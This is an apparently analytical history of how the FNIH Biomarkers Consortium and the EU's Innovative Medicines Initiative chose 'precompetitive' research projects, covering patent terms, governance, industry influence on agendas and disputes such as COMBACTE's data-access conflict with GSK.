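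The last term gave FNIH an unusual role, because inventors normally manage their own patents under the Biomarkers Consortium's general principles. The principles also bar FNIH from owning inventions that come out of a project, but an exclusive licence didn't breach that rule because the inventor remained the owner. The arrangement made it harder for one drug company in the trial to use a new patent on a test against the others. However, FNIH could grant a company an exclusive commercial licence within a limited field. This is hard to reconcile with what Menetski and colleagues wrote, that open sharing kept the consortium's projects from generating intellectual property for one party's exclusive use.

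Read literally, the rule against work that directly intersects with a company's compounds would have excluded I-SPY 2. The trial was designed to find out which patients respond to particular compounds, and a good result would help a compound's owner win approval for it. Pearl Huang gave the advantage that success would bring as her reason for not calling Merck's joint trial with AstraZeneca precompetitive, and that reason applies to I-SPY 2 too.

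The argument for calling I-SPY 2 precompetitive is that the companies used the same trial design, scans, biomarkers and comparison patients, and FNIH held a single FDA authorisation for testing all the drugs. Each company also chose whether to enter a compound, and exposed only its own product by doing so. The trial therefore fits the exclusion rule if the rule is meant only to stop the consortium from favouring one firm, but is an exception if the rule is meant to keep the consortium away from competition between products.

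### Where the precompetitive test went

Four descriptions of the consortium's tests, from about 2008 to 2024, differ in whether they mention competition at all.

| Date | What the committees looked for |
|---|---|
| 2008, for high-impact projects | The seven criteria from "important" to "collaborative" |
| February 2010 | Scientific merit, precompetitive quality and feasibility |
| 2019 | A clear medical and regulatory need; a sound plan; a high likelihood of success and expected impact; a clear advantage in doing the work as a consortium |
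| Undated web page, online in April 2024 | Suitability to the consortium's goals; scientific importance; clinical relevance; regulatory impact; feasibility and the potential to attract funding from several sectors |

The 2010 list of tests comes from Wholley, the 2019 list comes from Menetski and colleagues, and the last list comes from FNIH's page for people submitting project concepts. Only Wholley's list includes a test of whether a project is precompetitive.

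The absence of the word "precompetitive" from the later lists is weak evidence that committees stopped asking after 2010 whether projects were precompetitive. The word was also missing from the 2008 criteria, which Mayrand-Chung presented in an article where she explained that all the consortium's activities would be precompetitive. The lists also had different purposes. For instance, Wholley was summarising one stage of the process on a slide, while FNIH was advising applicants.

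There is better evidence that the consortium came to rely more on its terms for running projects. Menetski and colleagues still described the consortium as working in the precompetitive space, and explained this by how it ran its projects. All sides had a voice and shared the costs and risks, and everyone could use the results. FNIH also told applicants to review its policies on antitrust, patents, data sharing and conflicts of interest. By 2019, FNIH was raising money only after the executive committee had approved a plan, so companies could also still reject a project at that stage by declining to pay for it.

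Making results public stops one firm from keeping a discovery to itself, and requiring several funders screens out projects that help only one company, but neither safeguard protects a firm that a project would harm. If five drug companies pay for a free standard method of measuring a protein, a small company that sells its own test for that protein may lose much of its business. The drug companies would have no reason to withhold their money. Someone would have to ask whose products the project affects, and neither of the later lists includes that question.

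Dropping the word "precompetitive" may have lost nothing legally. In *Pre-Competition*, Contreras and Vertinsky (2016) found no US antitrust statute, regulation, agency guidance or court decision that recognised precompetitive activity or tried to define it. US antitrust agencies have said that rivals can restrict competition in research even before any product exists. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can avoid triple damages if they lose an antitrust case, but they can still be held liable. Contreras and Vertinsky argue that the label may encourage harmful agreements at an early stage of research and discourage useful ones later. On this view, a committee should ask how a particular project would affect competition, which is harder than deciding whether the research comes early enough.

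Vertinsky's *Patents, Partnerships, and the Pre-Competition Collaboration Myth in Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015) observes that policymakers directed partnerships towards areas they considered precompetitive partly because those areas typically had no patents to fight over. I-SPY 2 couldn't avoid patents this way, which is why it needed such detailed terms.

### What the projects produced

By February 2010 the consortium had launched seven projects at a total cost of about $14 million and completed one. By 2019 it had launched more than 30, according to Menetski and colleagues. These projects had produced over 50 publications and nine tools that drug companies were using to make decisions in trials. They had also helped advance 12 therapies towards approval and contributed to five FDA guidance documents and one FDA qualification, which is a formal decision that drug developers may rely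 on a biomarker for a stated purpose.

The launch figure doesn't quite match the table in the same article, which lists 30 approved projects, including three still raising money. Some rows may cover more than one project. Twelve of the 30 projects were at an early stage. Of the other 18, ten had got no further than publications that other scientists cited. All the authors worked for FNIH, NIH or a drug company, and one of them chaired the executive committee, so the article is largely the consortium's assessment of itself.

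In October 2018, the FDA qualified a set of six substances in urine that reveal kidney damage in early trials with healthy volunteers. Joseph Menetski, who led the consortium, told Borfitz that this suited a joint project because no company wants its drug to injure the kidneys, and every company wants to know as soon as possible if it does. The study was about as precompetitive as drug research can be, since a better warning sign helps every firm avoid the same harm without favouring anyone's compound.

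The consortium's work on antibiotics produced some of its clearest results. In 2010 the FDA asked it to find better ways of measuring success in trials for pneumonia and skin infections. Companies usually test a new antibiotic by showing that it isn't unacceptably worse than an existing one, which requires an outcome on which the existing drug has a known effect. The traditional outcome was whether the signs and symptoms of infection had cleared some time after treatment ended. The project team examined older studies and data from recent company trials and recommended measuring the response much earlier. For skin infections, it proposed checking after 48 hours whether the affected area had shrunk by at least 20 percent. For pneumonia caught outside hospital, it proposed tracking four symptoms, including cough and chest pain, over the first four days.

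The FDA changed its guidance after receiving the recommendations. Menetski and colleagues name eight antibacterial drugs that later won approval, or approval for wider use, based on trials that used the team's ideas. The project may not have caused these approvals, since the companies might have succeeded with other measures. But the FDA adopted the project's work and companies used it, which is a stronger record of use than the adiponectin project had.

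Other approved projects were similar. Two worked on sarcopenia, a loss of muscle in old age that makes people weak and prone to falls. Researchers had defined the term in different ways, which made it hard to test a treatment. Another project pooled data from placebo patients in Alzheimer's trials. Judging by their titles, most of the 30 projects were about how to measure or define a disease rather than about a particular company's drug.

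Figures after 2019 are less complete. Borfitz reports that in December 2019 the consortium had 22 active projects and members from nearly 60 private organisations. FNIH slides from March 2020 put the consortium's value at $95 million, almost seven times the 2010 figure. SeraCare's undated *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium Launches Project* reports the start of a project on blood tests for tumour DNA, one of the three that had been raising money. No later total for tools or FDA qualifications appears to be public, so the 2019 totals are only a minimum for 2026.

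The model still had supporters in September 2026. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (2026), a position paper of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, presents the consortium's autism project as an example of how to bring companies, universities and regulators together around precompetitive goals. The college was a contributing member of the consortium in 2010, so its judgement is not entirely independent.

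### The missing record of rejections

The consortium does not appear to have published a list of the concepts it rejected, or its committees' reasons for rejecting them, but a few proposals can be partly traced. Around the end of 2008, Mayrand-Chung named five high-impact projects for which the consortium was preparing plans. The 2019 table includes two of them, I-SPY 2 and a study of spinal fluid in Alzheimer's disease. It does not include the other three, which concerned tumour cells in the blood, a method of scanning prostate cancer, and biomarkers for immune suppression.

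Their absence doesn't prove that a committee rejected them, because the 2019 table also omits some approved projects. In February 2010 Wholley counted 15 projects that the consortium had launched or had fully planned and approved, but the table has only ten with an approval date of 2010 or earlier. It also leaves out the project on brain imaging and pain, which the executive committee approved before funders lost interest.

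The reasons also matter for another lost proposal, a prostate cancer project that Mayrand-Chung, the consortium's NIH director, listed as a candidate for launch in 2009. It would have counted tumour cells in the blood of men in a Phase III trial to see whether the count predicted their response to an experimental drug and their survival. The project seems to have been tied directly to one company's compound, which the exclusion rule was meant to prevent, yet it got far enough to be described in print. It is also missing from the 2019 table. A committee may have decided that it was too close to one product, but it is equally possible that nobody would pay for it or that the drug's owner preferred to do the work alone.

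Tests for tumour cells raised a further difficulty, because the companies that made them were competitors too. *Considerations in the development of circulating tumor cell technology for clinical use* (2012) proposed comparing these companies' proprietary technologies through a public-private partnership. Such a comparison could show that one participating company's product was worse than another's. The cancer project that the executive committee approved in 2017 would instead develop reference materials for tumour DNA tests, which are samples with known contents that any laboratory could use to check its own test. The committee may have preferred this because it ranked nobody's product, but its reasons aren't in the published record.

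Without a record of rejections, nobody outside the consortium can calculate how often concepts failed or tell whether competitive sensitivity ever decided the outcome. The 30 approved projects are consistent with a test that never stopped a project, though such a test, like the unused veto, may still have discouraged people from proposing one. They are also consistent with committees that often rejected projects as too sensitive, in which case companies may have used the test to block research that threatened their products.

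### The case against collaboration

Some critics doubted that rivals should do this kind of research together. In 2010 Vargas, Boutouyrie, Ostrowitzki and Santarelli published "Arguments against precompetitive collaboration" in *Clinical Pharmacology and Therapeutics*, the journal that had carried the adiponectin results. Mahajan and Gupta cite their article, along with one by members of the adiponectin team, as evidence that people had questioned whether such work was feasible and had noticed many pitfalls. They also warn, without citing a particular article for either concern, that joint projects are hard to manage and that partners may quarrel over patents and other rewards. Lawsuits could then add to the cost and delay that the collaboration was supposed to reduce.

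The journal also published articles that year by people who favoured such work. In *Practice and pitfalls of open-source precompetitive collaboration* (2010), Wagner, Prince and colleagues acknowledged the difficulties of the adiponectin project but concluded that research across companies was feasible. In *The Need for Precompetitive Integrative Bionetwork Disease Model Building* (2010), Friend argued that joint research was needed because drug developers didn't understand diseases well enough as disturbed networks in the body. He thought critics of drug discovery were right about its inefficiency but often missed this more basic problem.

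*The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science* (Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid, 2010) cites successful collaborations in other industries, such as computer chips and high-definition television. The comparison has limits, because television makers need a common standard for their sets to receive broadcasts, while two companies' drugs don't have to work together. Drug companies do have a common regulator, though. Menetski told Borfitz that the FDA can make better decisions if five companies bring it the same biomarker instead of five different ones.

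The consortium's record supports the critics on management more than on patents. The adiponectin team needed at least two years to analyse existing data, and the marker it studied did no better than a routine blood test. The legal template should have made later projects quicker, but no one has published a comparison of how long they took. Menetski said in 2019 that projects rarely involved intellectual property, and that when they did, licences were available to everyone. He had an interest in saying so, but most approved projects aimed at methods and definitions, where there is less to patent than in research on new compounds.

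Mahajan and Gupta also questioned whether the FDA, as a regulator, should form partnerships with particular drug companies, and they expected accusations of bias. By 2019 FDA officials held almost a third of the seats on the consortium's executive committee. The agency and more than 15 companies took part in a project on how to measure whether antibiotics work, and the FDA then revised its guidance for companies seeking approval. The project team submitted its recommendations to the FDA's public comment files, and any company could use the new measures. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouring particular firms, but it does less to address the concern that drug companies as a group were helping to set the standards for judging their own products.

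## 2008 to 2013: how Europe's research agenda did the screening

Drug companies had more formal control over the choice of joint projects in Europe than in the United States. The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) began in 2008 as a partnership between the European Union and the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), which represents research-based drug companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, acted for the EU. IMI published a strategic research agenda that fixed in advance which problems it would work on. Companies then wrote topics under the agenda, outside research teams applied to work on them, and independent scientists read the competing applications.

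### Public money and company staff

The Commission let companies lead because few had worked together in earlier EU programmes. The previous research programme had funded 608 health projects, of which 410 had an industrial partner. Only eight included more than one major drug company, according to the European Commission's *Analysis of the effects of a Joint Technology Initiative (JTI)* (2007). Commission staff blamed bureaucracy and topics that didn't match the research companies wanted. They also argued that no company had a commercial reason to pay alone for knowledge that would help its competitors. IMI's priorities would therefore be "demand-driven", and public institutions would adapt their work to those priorities.

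*Council Regulation (EC) No 73/2008* (Council of the European Union, 2007) set the budget at about €2 billion. The EU would pay up to €1 billion, and EFPIA's member companies would contribute at least as much in kind, mostly as staff time, equipment and materials. The companies could not receive any of the public money. Laverty and Meulien (2019) explain in *The Innovative Medicines Initiative* that it went to universities, research centres, smaller firms, patient groups and regulators. Both were senior managers at IMI, so they knew the process well but had an interest in defending it.

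A Governing Board approved calls for proposals, the final list of projects and changes to the agenda. The two founders, the Commission and EFPIA, had five votes each. Every decision needed three-quarters of the votes and the support of both founders, so either could block it. Universities, patient groups and small firms had no vote unless they joined IMI as contributing members. A Scientific Committee of up to 15 people from academia, patient organisations, industry and regulators had only an advisory role, as did a group of national representatives.

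The rule on contributions gave the companies more power than their votes did. The Commission could vote down a topic, but it couldn't make companies lend their scientists to one they disliked, and the EU had nothing to match if no company contributed.

### What the 2008 agenda included

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (2008) organised its agenda around the reasons drugs fail. By the estimate it used, at most 6 percent of compounds that enter formal toxicity tests in animals reach the market. Lack of efficacy accounted for 25 percent of failures, toxicity found before human trials for 20 percent, and safety problems in patients for 12 percent. The agenda grouped its recommendations under four bottlenecks. The examples in the table come from a list of early projects in the revised agenda (Innovative Medicines Initiative, 2011).

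| Bottleneck | Some of the recommendations | An early project |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting safety | A European centre for drug safety research; biomarkers of harm; computer models of toxicity | SAFE-T: biomarkers of damage to the liver, kidneys and blood vessels |
| Predicting efficacy | Better models of disease; networks for medical imaging; centres to validate biomarkers | NEWMEDS: biomarkers, tools and models for schizophrenia and depression |
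| Knowledge management | Common data standards; tools for combining data from different sources | Open PHACTS: an open platform of data for drug discovery |
| Education and training | A European Medicines Research Academy; courses in drug development and safety | EMTRAIN: a European platform for training in how medicines develop |

IMI started with two definitions of precompetitive research. The agenda defined it as research where companies don't mind their competitors having equal access to the results, and the regulation defined it as research on the tools and methodologies used in drug development. An outsider can apply the regulation's definition by reading a proposal, but only companies can apply the agenda's, because only they know what they would mind sharing. The definitions usually give the same answer, except when a company has a laboratory method that gives it an advantage over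 competitors. The regulation would allow joint research on the method because it is a tool, while the agenda would leave the decision to the company.

The agenda's chapter on efficacy excluded research on specific drugs or on how individual molecules behave, because the work had to be precompetitive "from the pharmaceutical industry standpoint". The chapter covered only five groups of disease: cancer, brain disorders, inflammatory diseases, metabolic diseases and infections. IMI said it chose them because of medical need and the chance of progress.

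The cancer proposals did not specifically cover the search for new drug targets. Competition may have been one reason, since about 45 percent of all new compounds in development were for cancer. Researchers also already had many possible targets and didn't know which ones mattered, so checking them was more urgent than finding others.

The experts who worked on the safety of medicines already on sale rejected a ban on studying particular drugs. They argued that research on side effects, even when it concentrates on methods, can't be separated from individual medicines or classes of medicine. They kept this research on the agenda on the understanding that it would emphasise methods. Another safety proposal, on tumours that some drugs cause in rats and mice, gave high priority to PPAR agonists, the class of diabetes drugs in the Biomarkers Consortium's adiponectin study. Companies needed to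 know whether the tumours indicated a risk to people, and the answer would affect every firm with a drug in the class.

Under the agenda, companies would also put toxicity results into a common database, including results on compounds they had abandoned. The database might group results by type of drug without naming the compound, or include chemical structures if feasible. The planners left questions of competition and proprietary information for later, and suggested longer market exclusivity as a possible reward for companies. They also wanted regulators to help pool results from patients given a placebo.

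### Who shaped the list

The drug companies' research directors proposed the first list of problems. At a meeting the Commission held in Brussels in October 2004, companies, academics and others agreed to the list. EFPIA and the Commission then ran workshops to turn it into an agenda. By 2007 the Research Directors Group represented 24 companies, including Pfizer, Novartis, Roche and GSK.

About 350 people contributed to the agenda from January 2005:

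| Group | Share of contributors |
|---|---|
| Academia | 35% |
| Drug companies and other large companies | 30% |
| Small and medium-sized firms | 13% |
| Regulators | 7% |
| European Commission | 5% |
| Patient organisations | 3% |
| Others | 7% |

Academics were the largest group, so companies did not write the agenda alone. The workshops also changed its content. Participants at one in April 2005 concluded that drug research was not adequately meeting patients' needs, and the agenda came to include proposals for involving patients in the design of trials. But the companies' research directors had already selected the problems, and the people they consulted mostly added detail.

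### What changed in 2011

The Scientific Committee led the revision of the agenda, beginning in 2010 with a report on promising research in universities and small firms. IMI held workshops and asked for comments, and the committee submitted a new draft in early 2011. EFPIA's research directors commented on both the report and the draft, and both founders had to approve the result. Academics and other outside experts therefore had a larger part in drafting, but the companies kept their influence over the final text.

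The committee considered the four-bottleneck structure neither comprehensive nor focused enough and replaced it with seven areas: patients; diseases and drug efficacy; knowledge management; research strategies; drug development and regulation; tools and techniques; and science communication. Safety was no longer a main heading but remained one of ten established priorities. Patients became a separate area partly because new technology let researchers collect information on a drug's effects directly from them.

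The revised agenda also broadened the definition of precompetitive research beyond work on tools. It now covered research that was "capability driven and not product driven", including work that did not lead directly to the approval of a medicine. A project could study almost anything about a disease or a type of compound as long as its goal was not a particular product.

Eight new priorities took IMI closer to the companies' own work. Three covered how drugs interact with the body at the molecular level, how drug compounds are made, and how they are turned into usable medicines. Aidan Power of Pfizer had described a similar change of attitude to chemistry in 2010, so the new priorities may reflect a wider shift in what companies were willing to share. A fourth priority was to reclassify diseases by their molecular causes. The committee expected this work to identify new drug targets, which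 the 2008 cancer proposals had not specifically sought. The remaining four covered rare diseases, the study of whole biological systems, stem cells and imaging.

The revision also introduced "Think Big" projects, in areas where as many companies as possible could work together. According to the Innovative Medicines Initiative's *Annual Activity Report 2010*, participants from EFPIA had recommended such projects at a workshop in June 2010. The initiative included two of them in its fourth call, in 2011. A large coalition brings more data and money, but it favours subjects that hardly any company wants to keep to itself.

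### One topic from draft to project

QuIC-ConCePT, a project from the second call, aimed to standardise imaging biomarkers for the first human trials of cancer drugs. Imaging biomarkers are signs of disease or of response to treatment that doctors can measure on a scan. The 2008 agenda had listed them as a need in cancer research, so the subject was open to joint work before anyone wrote the call topic.

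A topic began when companies agreed that they had a problem in common. They decided what to study and what staff and other resources to commit. Laverty and Meulien describe this step as it worked by 2019, but the arrangement was already similar in 2010. That summer, topic writers from EFPIA worked with IMI's permanent staff on the texts for the third call. IMI then consulted EFPIA and the Commission again, and the Governing Board approved the call.

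By 2019 the Scientific Committee and the national representatives also commented on each text before the board voted. Their role in the first calls is less clear. The regulation let them advise on each year's scientific priorities, which were set before the topics, and the Commission reported in 2011 that IMI had sought their views on the fourth call.

IMI published the second call on 27 November 2009. It had nine topics, each with a group of companies already attached. 124 teams submitted short proposals, involving 1,294 applicants from 27 countries. Panels of independent experts judged the proposals on scientific or technological excellence, partnership, the quality of the team, and the work plan and budget. Two coordinators from the companies behind each topic took part in the panel, but they could not vote or take part in the final assessment.

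On 16 March 2010 the board invited the nine highest-ranked teams to continue. Each team then joined the companies that had prepared its topic, and together they wrote a full proposal, due on 28 June. Independent experts reviewed the full proposals without the companies' coordinators present. They passed all nine but recommended merging two, so the board approved eight projects that September. The partners finished negotiating by November, and research was due to start by April 2011. IMI would pay €80.7 million for the eight projects, and companies would contribute an estimated €65.9 million in kind.

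The partners also had to sign a contract with one another on access to data, patents and how the project would run. IMI took no part in these talks. A company could therefore respond to competitive sensitivity at several points:

| Stage | Who took part | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Research directors proposed problems; about 350 people contributed | Leave a subject out or describe it narrowly |
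| Call topic | Companies wrote the text; IMI staff and the Commission commented; the board approved it | Decline to propose or support the topic, or change its wording |
| First ranking | Independent experts voted; company coordinators attended | Raise a concern in discussion |
| Full proposal | The winning team and the companies | Limit the tasks, data or materials |
| Contract between partners | All members of the project | Restrict access to its data and keep its existing patents |

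The independent experts ranked applicants on four criteria, none of which concerned competition between companies. They chose the best team for a topic and had no formal duty to ask whose products the topic might affect. The Commission could ask that question before the board approved a call, but it knew less than the companies did about their unpublished plans.

### What passed and what companies shared

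NEWMEDS, one of 15 projects from the first call, worked on better ways to test treatments for schizophrenia and depression. The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) described the project's goal as developing biomarkers, tools and models that would allow more targeted treatments. This fits both of IMI's original definitions, because a better model of schizophrenia would help any company with a drug for it. Work on targeted treatment is harder to classify, since it requires knowing which patients respond to which drugs. If researchers had asked that question about one company's compound, the project would have resembled the kind of study the Biomarkers Consortium declined to do. Whether the project was precompetitive therefore depended on whose drugs the researchers examined and what they let the other partners see, as well as on its topic.

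The record is clearer on what companies gave to eTOX, another project from the first call. All the companies involved supplied old reports on the toxicity of their compounds. The project put them into a database and used it to develop computer models that could better predict whether a new compound would be toxic. The 2008 agenda had called for both the data and the models. A rival can learn something about a company's chemistry from such reports, but old ones reveal less about current plans than results on a drug still in trials.

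IMI's patent rules also made sharing easier. Partners kept what they already owned and listed it before the project began. Whoever made an invention during the project owned it, and all partners got the access they needed to carry out the work. They could negotiate commercial use separately.

### Did silence keep sensitive subjects out?

The companies chose the topics, so if none of them proposed a subject, no independent panel would see an application on it. It is reasonable to infer from this process that companies left out some subjects because they were sensitive, but neither the two agendas nor Laverty and Meulien's account names an example.

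The main safety recommendation of the 2008 agenda was an independent European Centre of Drug Safety Research, with its own directors and staff, which would start projects and hold the shared database. No such centre appears among the projects of the first two calls or the topics of the third. IMI funded separate projects on several of the centre's planned tasks, including biomarkers of organ damage, tumours in animals, the toxicity database and training. Companies may have disliked an independent body holding their data, or they may have thought the centre too expensive or slow to set up. A recommendation lapsed if no one turned it into a topic, so nobody had to reject the centre publicly or give a reason.

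One company's silence wouldn't usually have been enough to keep a subject out, because each topic needed only a group of willing companies. If Roche had a secret programme on a protein and five competitors wanted to study that protein together, Roche could stay out of the project, but to stop it, Roche would have had to object openly and persuade the others. Silence was most likely to keep a subject out when most companies with a stake in it had something to hide.

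Scientists outside the companies reviewed the agenda, first in the workshops and later through the Scientific Committee, but its headings were broad. A heading such as "brain disorders" could cover hundreds of possible projects, and the companies decided which became topics. Outsiders could therefore see that IMI worked on schizophrenia, but not which schizophrenia studies the companies had considered and left out.

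### What the official evaluations found

Six independent experts completed the first official evaluation of IMI in December 2010. They were positive overall and thought its projects addressed "problems of immediate relevance to industry and future public health". They were less satisfied with how IMI's governing bodies worked together, and reported complaints about funding rates and the sharing of patents. They wanted IMI to make more use of the Scientific Committee and the national representatives, according to the European Commission's *Report on the first interim evaluation of the Innovative Medicine Initiative* (2011). The Commission agreed and said it would keep asking both for input on topics.

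The Commission wanted the companies to keep the lead. It wrote that leadership on the agenda and the calls "must come from EFPIA", and regretted only that the revision of the agenda had been slower than it would have liked. In the same document, it wrote that topics in a partnership for hydrogen and fuel cells should serve the programme's objectives, and that this should prevail over "specific industrial interests". It didn't set a similar rule for IMI.

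The experts also asked IMI to find a use for excellent proposals that had not won funding. In the second call, 115 of the 124 teams did not advance past the first ranking. The Commission agreed that the runners-up had significant potential but doubted that anyone would fund them as proposed. Scientists whose ideas fitted none of the topics couldn't even apply.

Public criticism at the time seems to have focused more on the terms of participation than on the choice of topics. In July 2010 several groups of research organisations issued EARTO's *Joint Statement on the Innovative Medicines Initiative* (2010), which raised concerns about patents and the funding model. (EARTO is an association of European research and technology organisations.) Universities had reason to notice these problems first, because they encountered them when signing contracts. The calls also attracted many applicants.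 PharmTech's *Can IMI Deliver Real Innovation for Europe?* reports that the first call drew 138 short proposals for 18 topics. The second drew nearly as many for half the number of topics.

A second official evaluation, completed in 2013, covered IMI and partnerships in aviation and fuel cells. The European Parliament's *Establishment of the Innovative Medicines Initiative Joint Undertaking* (2014) reports that the evaluation found all three had achieved their objectives and should continue. By then IMI had issued ten calls and had about 40 projects under way, according to EU Monitor, and it launched its last call under the first programme on 11 December 2013. These results show that companies would commit people and data to subjects they had chosen. They are weaker evidence that those subjects were the most useful ones, because nobody could compare them with the subjects left out.

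### Screening the agenda or screening each proposal

A university laboratory with an idea for a standard blood test could take it straight to the Biomarkers Consortium in the United States. In Europe, it could suggest a change to the research agenda, but it would still have to wait for companies to write and publish a topic that covered the protein it wanted to measure.

The European method was better at keeping companies' secrets. On an American steering committee, a company that didn't want a study of the protein had to object to it and risk giving itself away. In Europe, the company could support other topics instead, and its rivals could explain that choice in many ways, such as a lack of interest in the disease or a shortage of staff.

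Funding was also more certain because companies committed resources before IMI published a topic, so applicants knew industry wanted the work. Reading 124 proposals took a lot of work, but the panels didn't have to spend time on subjects no company would support.

In return, IMI gave up some of the precision of reading each proposal. A call topic was more specific than the agenda, and companies could word it to keep competitive work out, but they had to do so before they knew which team would win, what methods it would bring or which patents it held. A small firm with its own test for the protein might learn of the project only when the call came out, and it had no vote on whether to include the topic.

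The two methods became more alike over time. The Biomarkers Consortium's committees had begun to look for projects themselves, so company scientists there could also steer the choice early. IMI still examined full proposals and let partners negotiate access to data. The main difference was how outsiders could correct a mistake. A university that disagreed with an American committee could revise its concept and try again. If European companies had wrongly left a subject out, its supporters had to persuade them to write a topic on it. If the agenda didn't cover the subject either, they might have to wait for a revision, and the first revision took three years.

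## 2014 to 2026: the dispute over who set Europe's agenda

IMI's second programme, IMI2, began in 2014 with the same two founders and a larger budget. It let companies work together on medicines and vaccines as well as on the tools for developing them. In 2020 two campaign groups accused the drug industry of controlling what IMI studied. Their evidence included unpublished minutes of IMI board meetings. By then the partners were planning a successor, the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI), which took over in 2021 and brought in other health industries.

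### What an even split of votes meant

*Council Regulation (EU) No 557/2014* (2014) committed the EU to pay up to €1.638 billion for IMI2. EFPIA's member companies would contribute at least €1.425 billion, again mostly in kind.

A Governing Board of five Commission representatives and five from EFPIA ran the programme. Each year it adopted a work plan that fixed the call topics. It first had to consult the Scientific Committee and the group of national representatives, but it didn't have to follow their advice. If it rejected a recommendation from the national representatives, it had to give them its reasons, but it had no such duty to the Scientific Committee. The Scientific Committee shrank from a maximum of 15 members to 11, drawn from academia, industry and regulators, and patient organisations were no longer listed as a source of members.

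The board was supposed to look for consensus. If it failed, a decision needed 75 percent of all votes, counting those of absent members. The Commission held 50 percent and had to cast them together. EFPIA held the other 50 percent as long as no other organisation joined as a full member, and it could divide them among its representatives. If each of its five representatives had 10 percent, it would take three of them to block a topic the Commission supported, since two opponents would leave 80 percent in favour and three would leave 70.

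As in the first programme, either side could therefore block a subject. If the Commission and the companies each listed ten subjects, with four in common, the board could approve only those four. An even split of votes limits a programme to subjects both sides accept, rather than producing one halfway between public and commercial priorities.

The outcome also depends on who writes the proposals. If companies draft the topics, they can start with the ones they like best, and the Commission has to accept them, bargain over the wording or refuse. The two sides lose different amounts if they deadlock. If the board rejects a topic on a profitable disease, a company can study the disease on its own. The Commission could fund work on an unprofitable disease through its other research programmes, but without the companies' compounds, data and staff.

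### From tools to treatments

In its agenda for IMI2, the Innovative Medicines Initiative (2014) divided the work into four areas: drug targets and biomarkers, new designs for clinical trials, new medicines, and programmes to help patients take their medicines as prescribed. It named 11 disease groups and vaccines as priorities, whereas the 2008 agenda's chapter on efficacy had covered only five disease groups.

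The wider scope brought IMI closer to medical practice. Researchers would develop measures of whether a treatment improved the things patients cared about, and use phones and tablets to collect data on how drugs worked outside trials. The 2011 revision had already made patients a separate area of research, but the new agenda also covered what happens after a doctor prescribes a drug.

IMI would choose projects by three criteria. The first was how well a project matched EU research priorities and the World Health Organization's list of diseases that most needed new medicines. The others were whether the project needed both public and private partners, and whether another initiative was already doing the work. None of the criteria concerned competitive sensitivity.

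The largest change was a plan to develop new drugs jointly where low returns had driven companies away. The agenda gave antibiotic resistance and stroke as examples. IMI2's statutes gave priority to Phase I and II trials, but also allowed IMI to fund Phase III trials and studies of drugs already on sale if they addressed an unmet medical need and were "either non-competitive or pre-competitive". In 2010 Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly had wanted joint work to end at the first evidence that a drug works in patients, but IMI2 could fund work well past that point.

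The statutes' wording allows for two reasons to work together. Research on a common tool can be precompetitive because it comes before companies compete over products, while a late trial of a new antibiotic can be non-competitive because nobody expects to earn much from the drug. The second reason protects the partners less, because a market can appear later and the drug's owner will then want to control the results.

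### Antibiotics and Ebola vaccines

COMBACTE, an antibiotics project that began in 2013, ran into this problem. It aimed to find better ways to design and run trials of new antibiotics, and it received more than €100 million in EU money. It also included a trial of an antibiotic owned by GSK. The Mario Negri Institute, a non-profit research centre in Italy, left the project in a dispute over that trial, according to *More private than public*, a 2020 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

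GSK had drafted an agreement of about 90 pages. The institute said that its researchers would have had to ask GSK's permission to see data from their own trial, and that GSK could have blocked publication at any time after the study ended. GSK argued that it needed secrecy while regulators considered the drug. The institute offered to wait two years before publishing, but GSK refused. An official involved in IMI told the institute that IMI could not interfere, because the partners set their own terms.

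The institute also objected to GSK's choice of comparison drug. Herman Goossens of the University of Antwerp, who stayed in the project, said the drug would not have been his first choice either. He regarded the limits on data as an inevitable drawback of working with a large drug company.

COMBACTE was only partly precompetitive. By February 2018 it had built a network of more than 890 clinical sites in 37 countries, which any company with a new antibiotic might want to use. The network fits all of IMI's earlier definitions of precompetitive research, but the trial of GSK's drug fits none of them. The trial was research on a product, and GSK objected even to its own partners having free access to the results. Calling the whole project precompetitive hid the partners' conflicting interests in the trial.

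The Ebola projects were also tied to products. Few companies had invested in Ebola before the 2014 outbreak in West Africa, and the Commission then asked IMI to treat it as urgent. Johnson & Johnson sped up development of a stalled vaccine after IMI made the disease a priority, and IMI projects took that vaccine through Phase I and II trials. Another project, VSV-EBOVAC, received nearly €5 million to study the safety of a different vaccine and the immune response to it. A Canadian government laboratory had developed this vaccine. A small company, NewLink Genetics, had licensed it for about $205,000 and then licensed it to Merck for $50 million plus royalties.

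Two large companies therefore had competing vaccines, and public money helped to test both. The work was hardly precompetitive as the term was used in 2008 or 2011. The better argument for it was that people were dying and the companies had shown little interest in doing the research alone. "Precompetitive" had begun to cover research that the market neglected, as well as research rivals could safely share.

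Pierre Meulien, then IMI's executive director, told the campaigners in October 2019 that it was "not possible to define the precompetitive space because it changes over time". They took this to mean that research was precompetitive if companies agreed to do it together. The 2008 agenda had used a similar definition, based on what companies didn't mind their competitors seeing.

That definition suggests IMI would share its results widely. It aimed for half of IMI2's projects to make their databases, tools or other outputs available beyond the partners, with or without a fee. The figure for 2018 was 19 percent, though many projects were still running and may have had little to share yet.

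### The campaigners' case

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against business influence on EU policy. It produced the report with Global Health Advocates, which campaigns on health in poorer countries. The report is advocacy, because both groups wanted to change the successor to IMI2, which the Commission and EFPIA were then designing. But its sources include IMI's founding laws, official evaluations, interviews with members of the Scientific Committee and documents released under freedom-of-information rules.

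The campaigners argued that industry dominated every step from the research agenda to the final call topics. EFPIA had prepared the agenda. Seven bodies called Strategic Governing Groups, each covering a field such as cancer or immunology, then developed the topics. The Commission and the Scientific Committee had members on these groups, but drug company representatives outnumbered them by as many as 20 to one. Companies could count the time their staff spent in the groups towards their contribution to IMI.

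The campaigners' strongest evidence was an evaluation of IMI2 that independent experts completed for the Commission in 2017. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the experts found that the Strategic Governing Groups had a very significant effect on the choice of topics, while the Scientific Committee and the national representatives had no significant influence on IMI2's activities. The experts called the agenda-setting "not transparent and too much top-down industry driven". Industry thought its large role was justified because companies supplied half the budget of each project.

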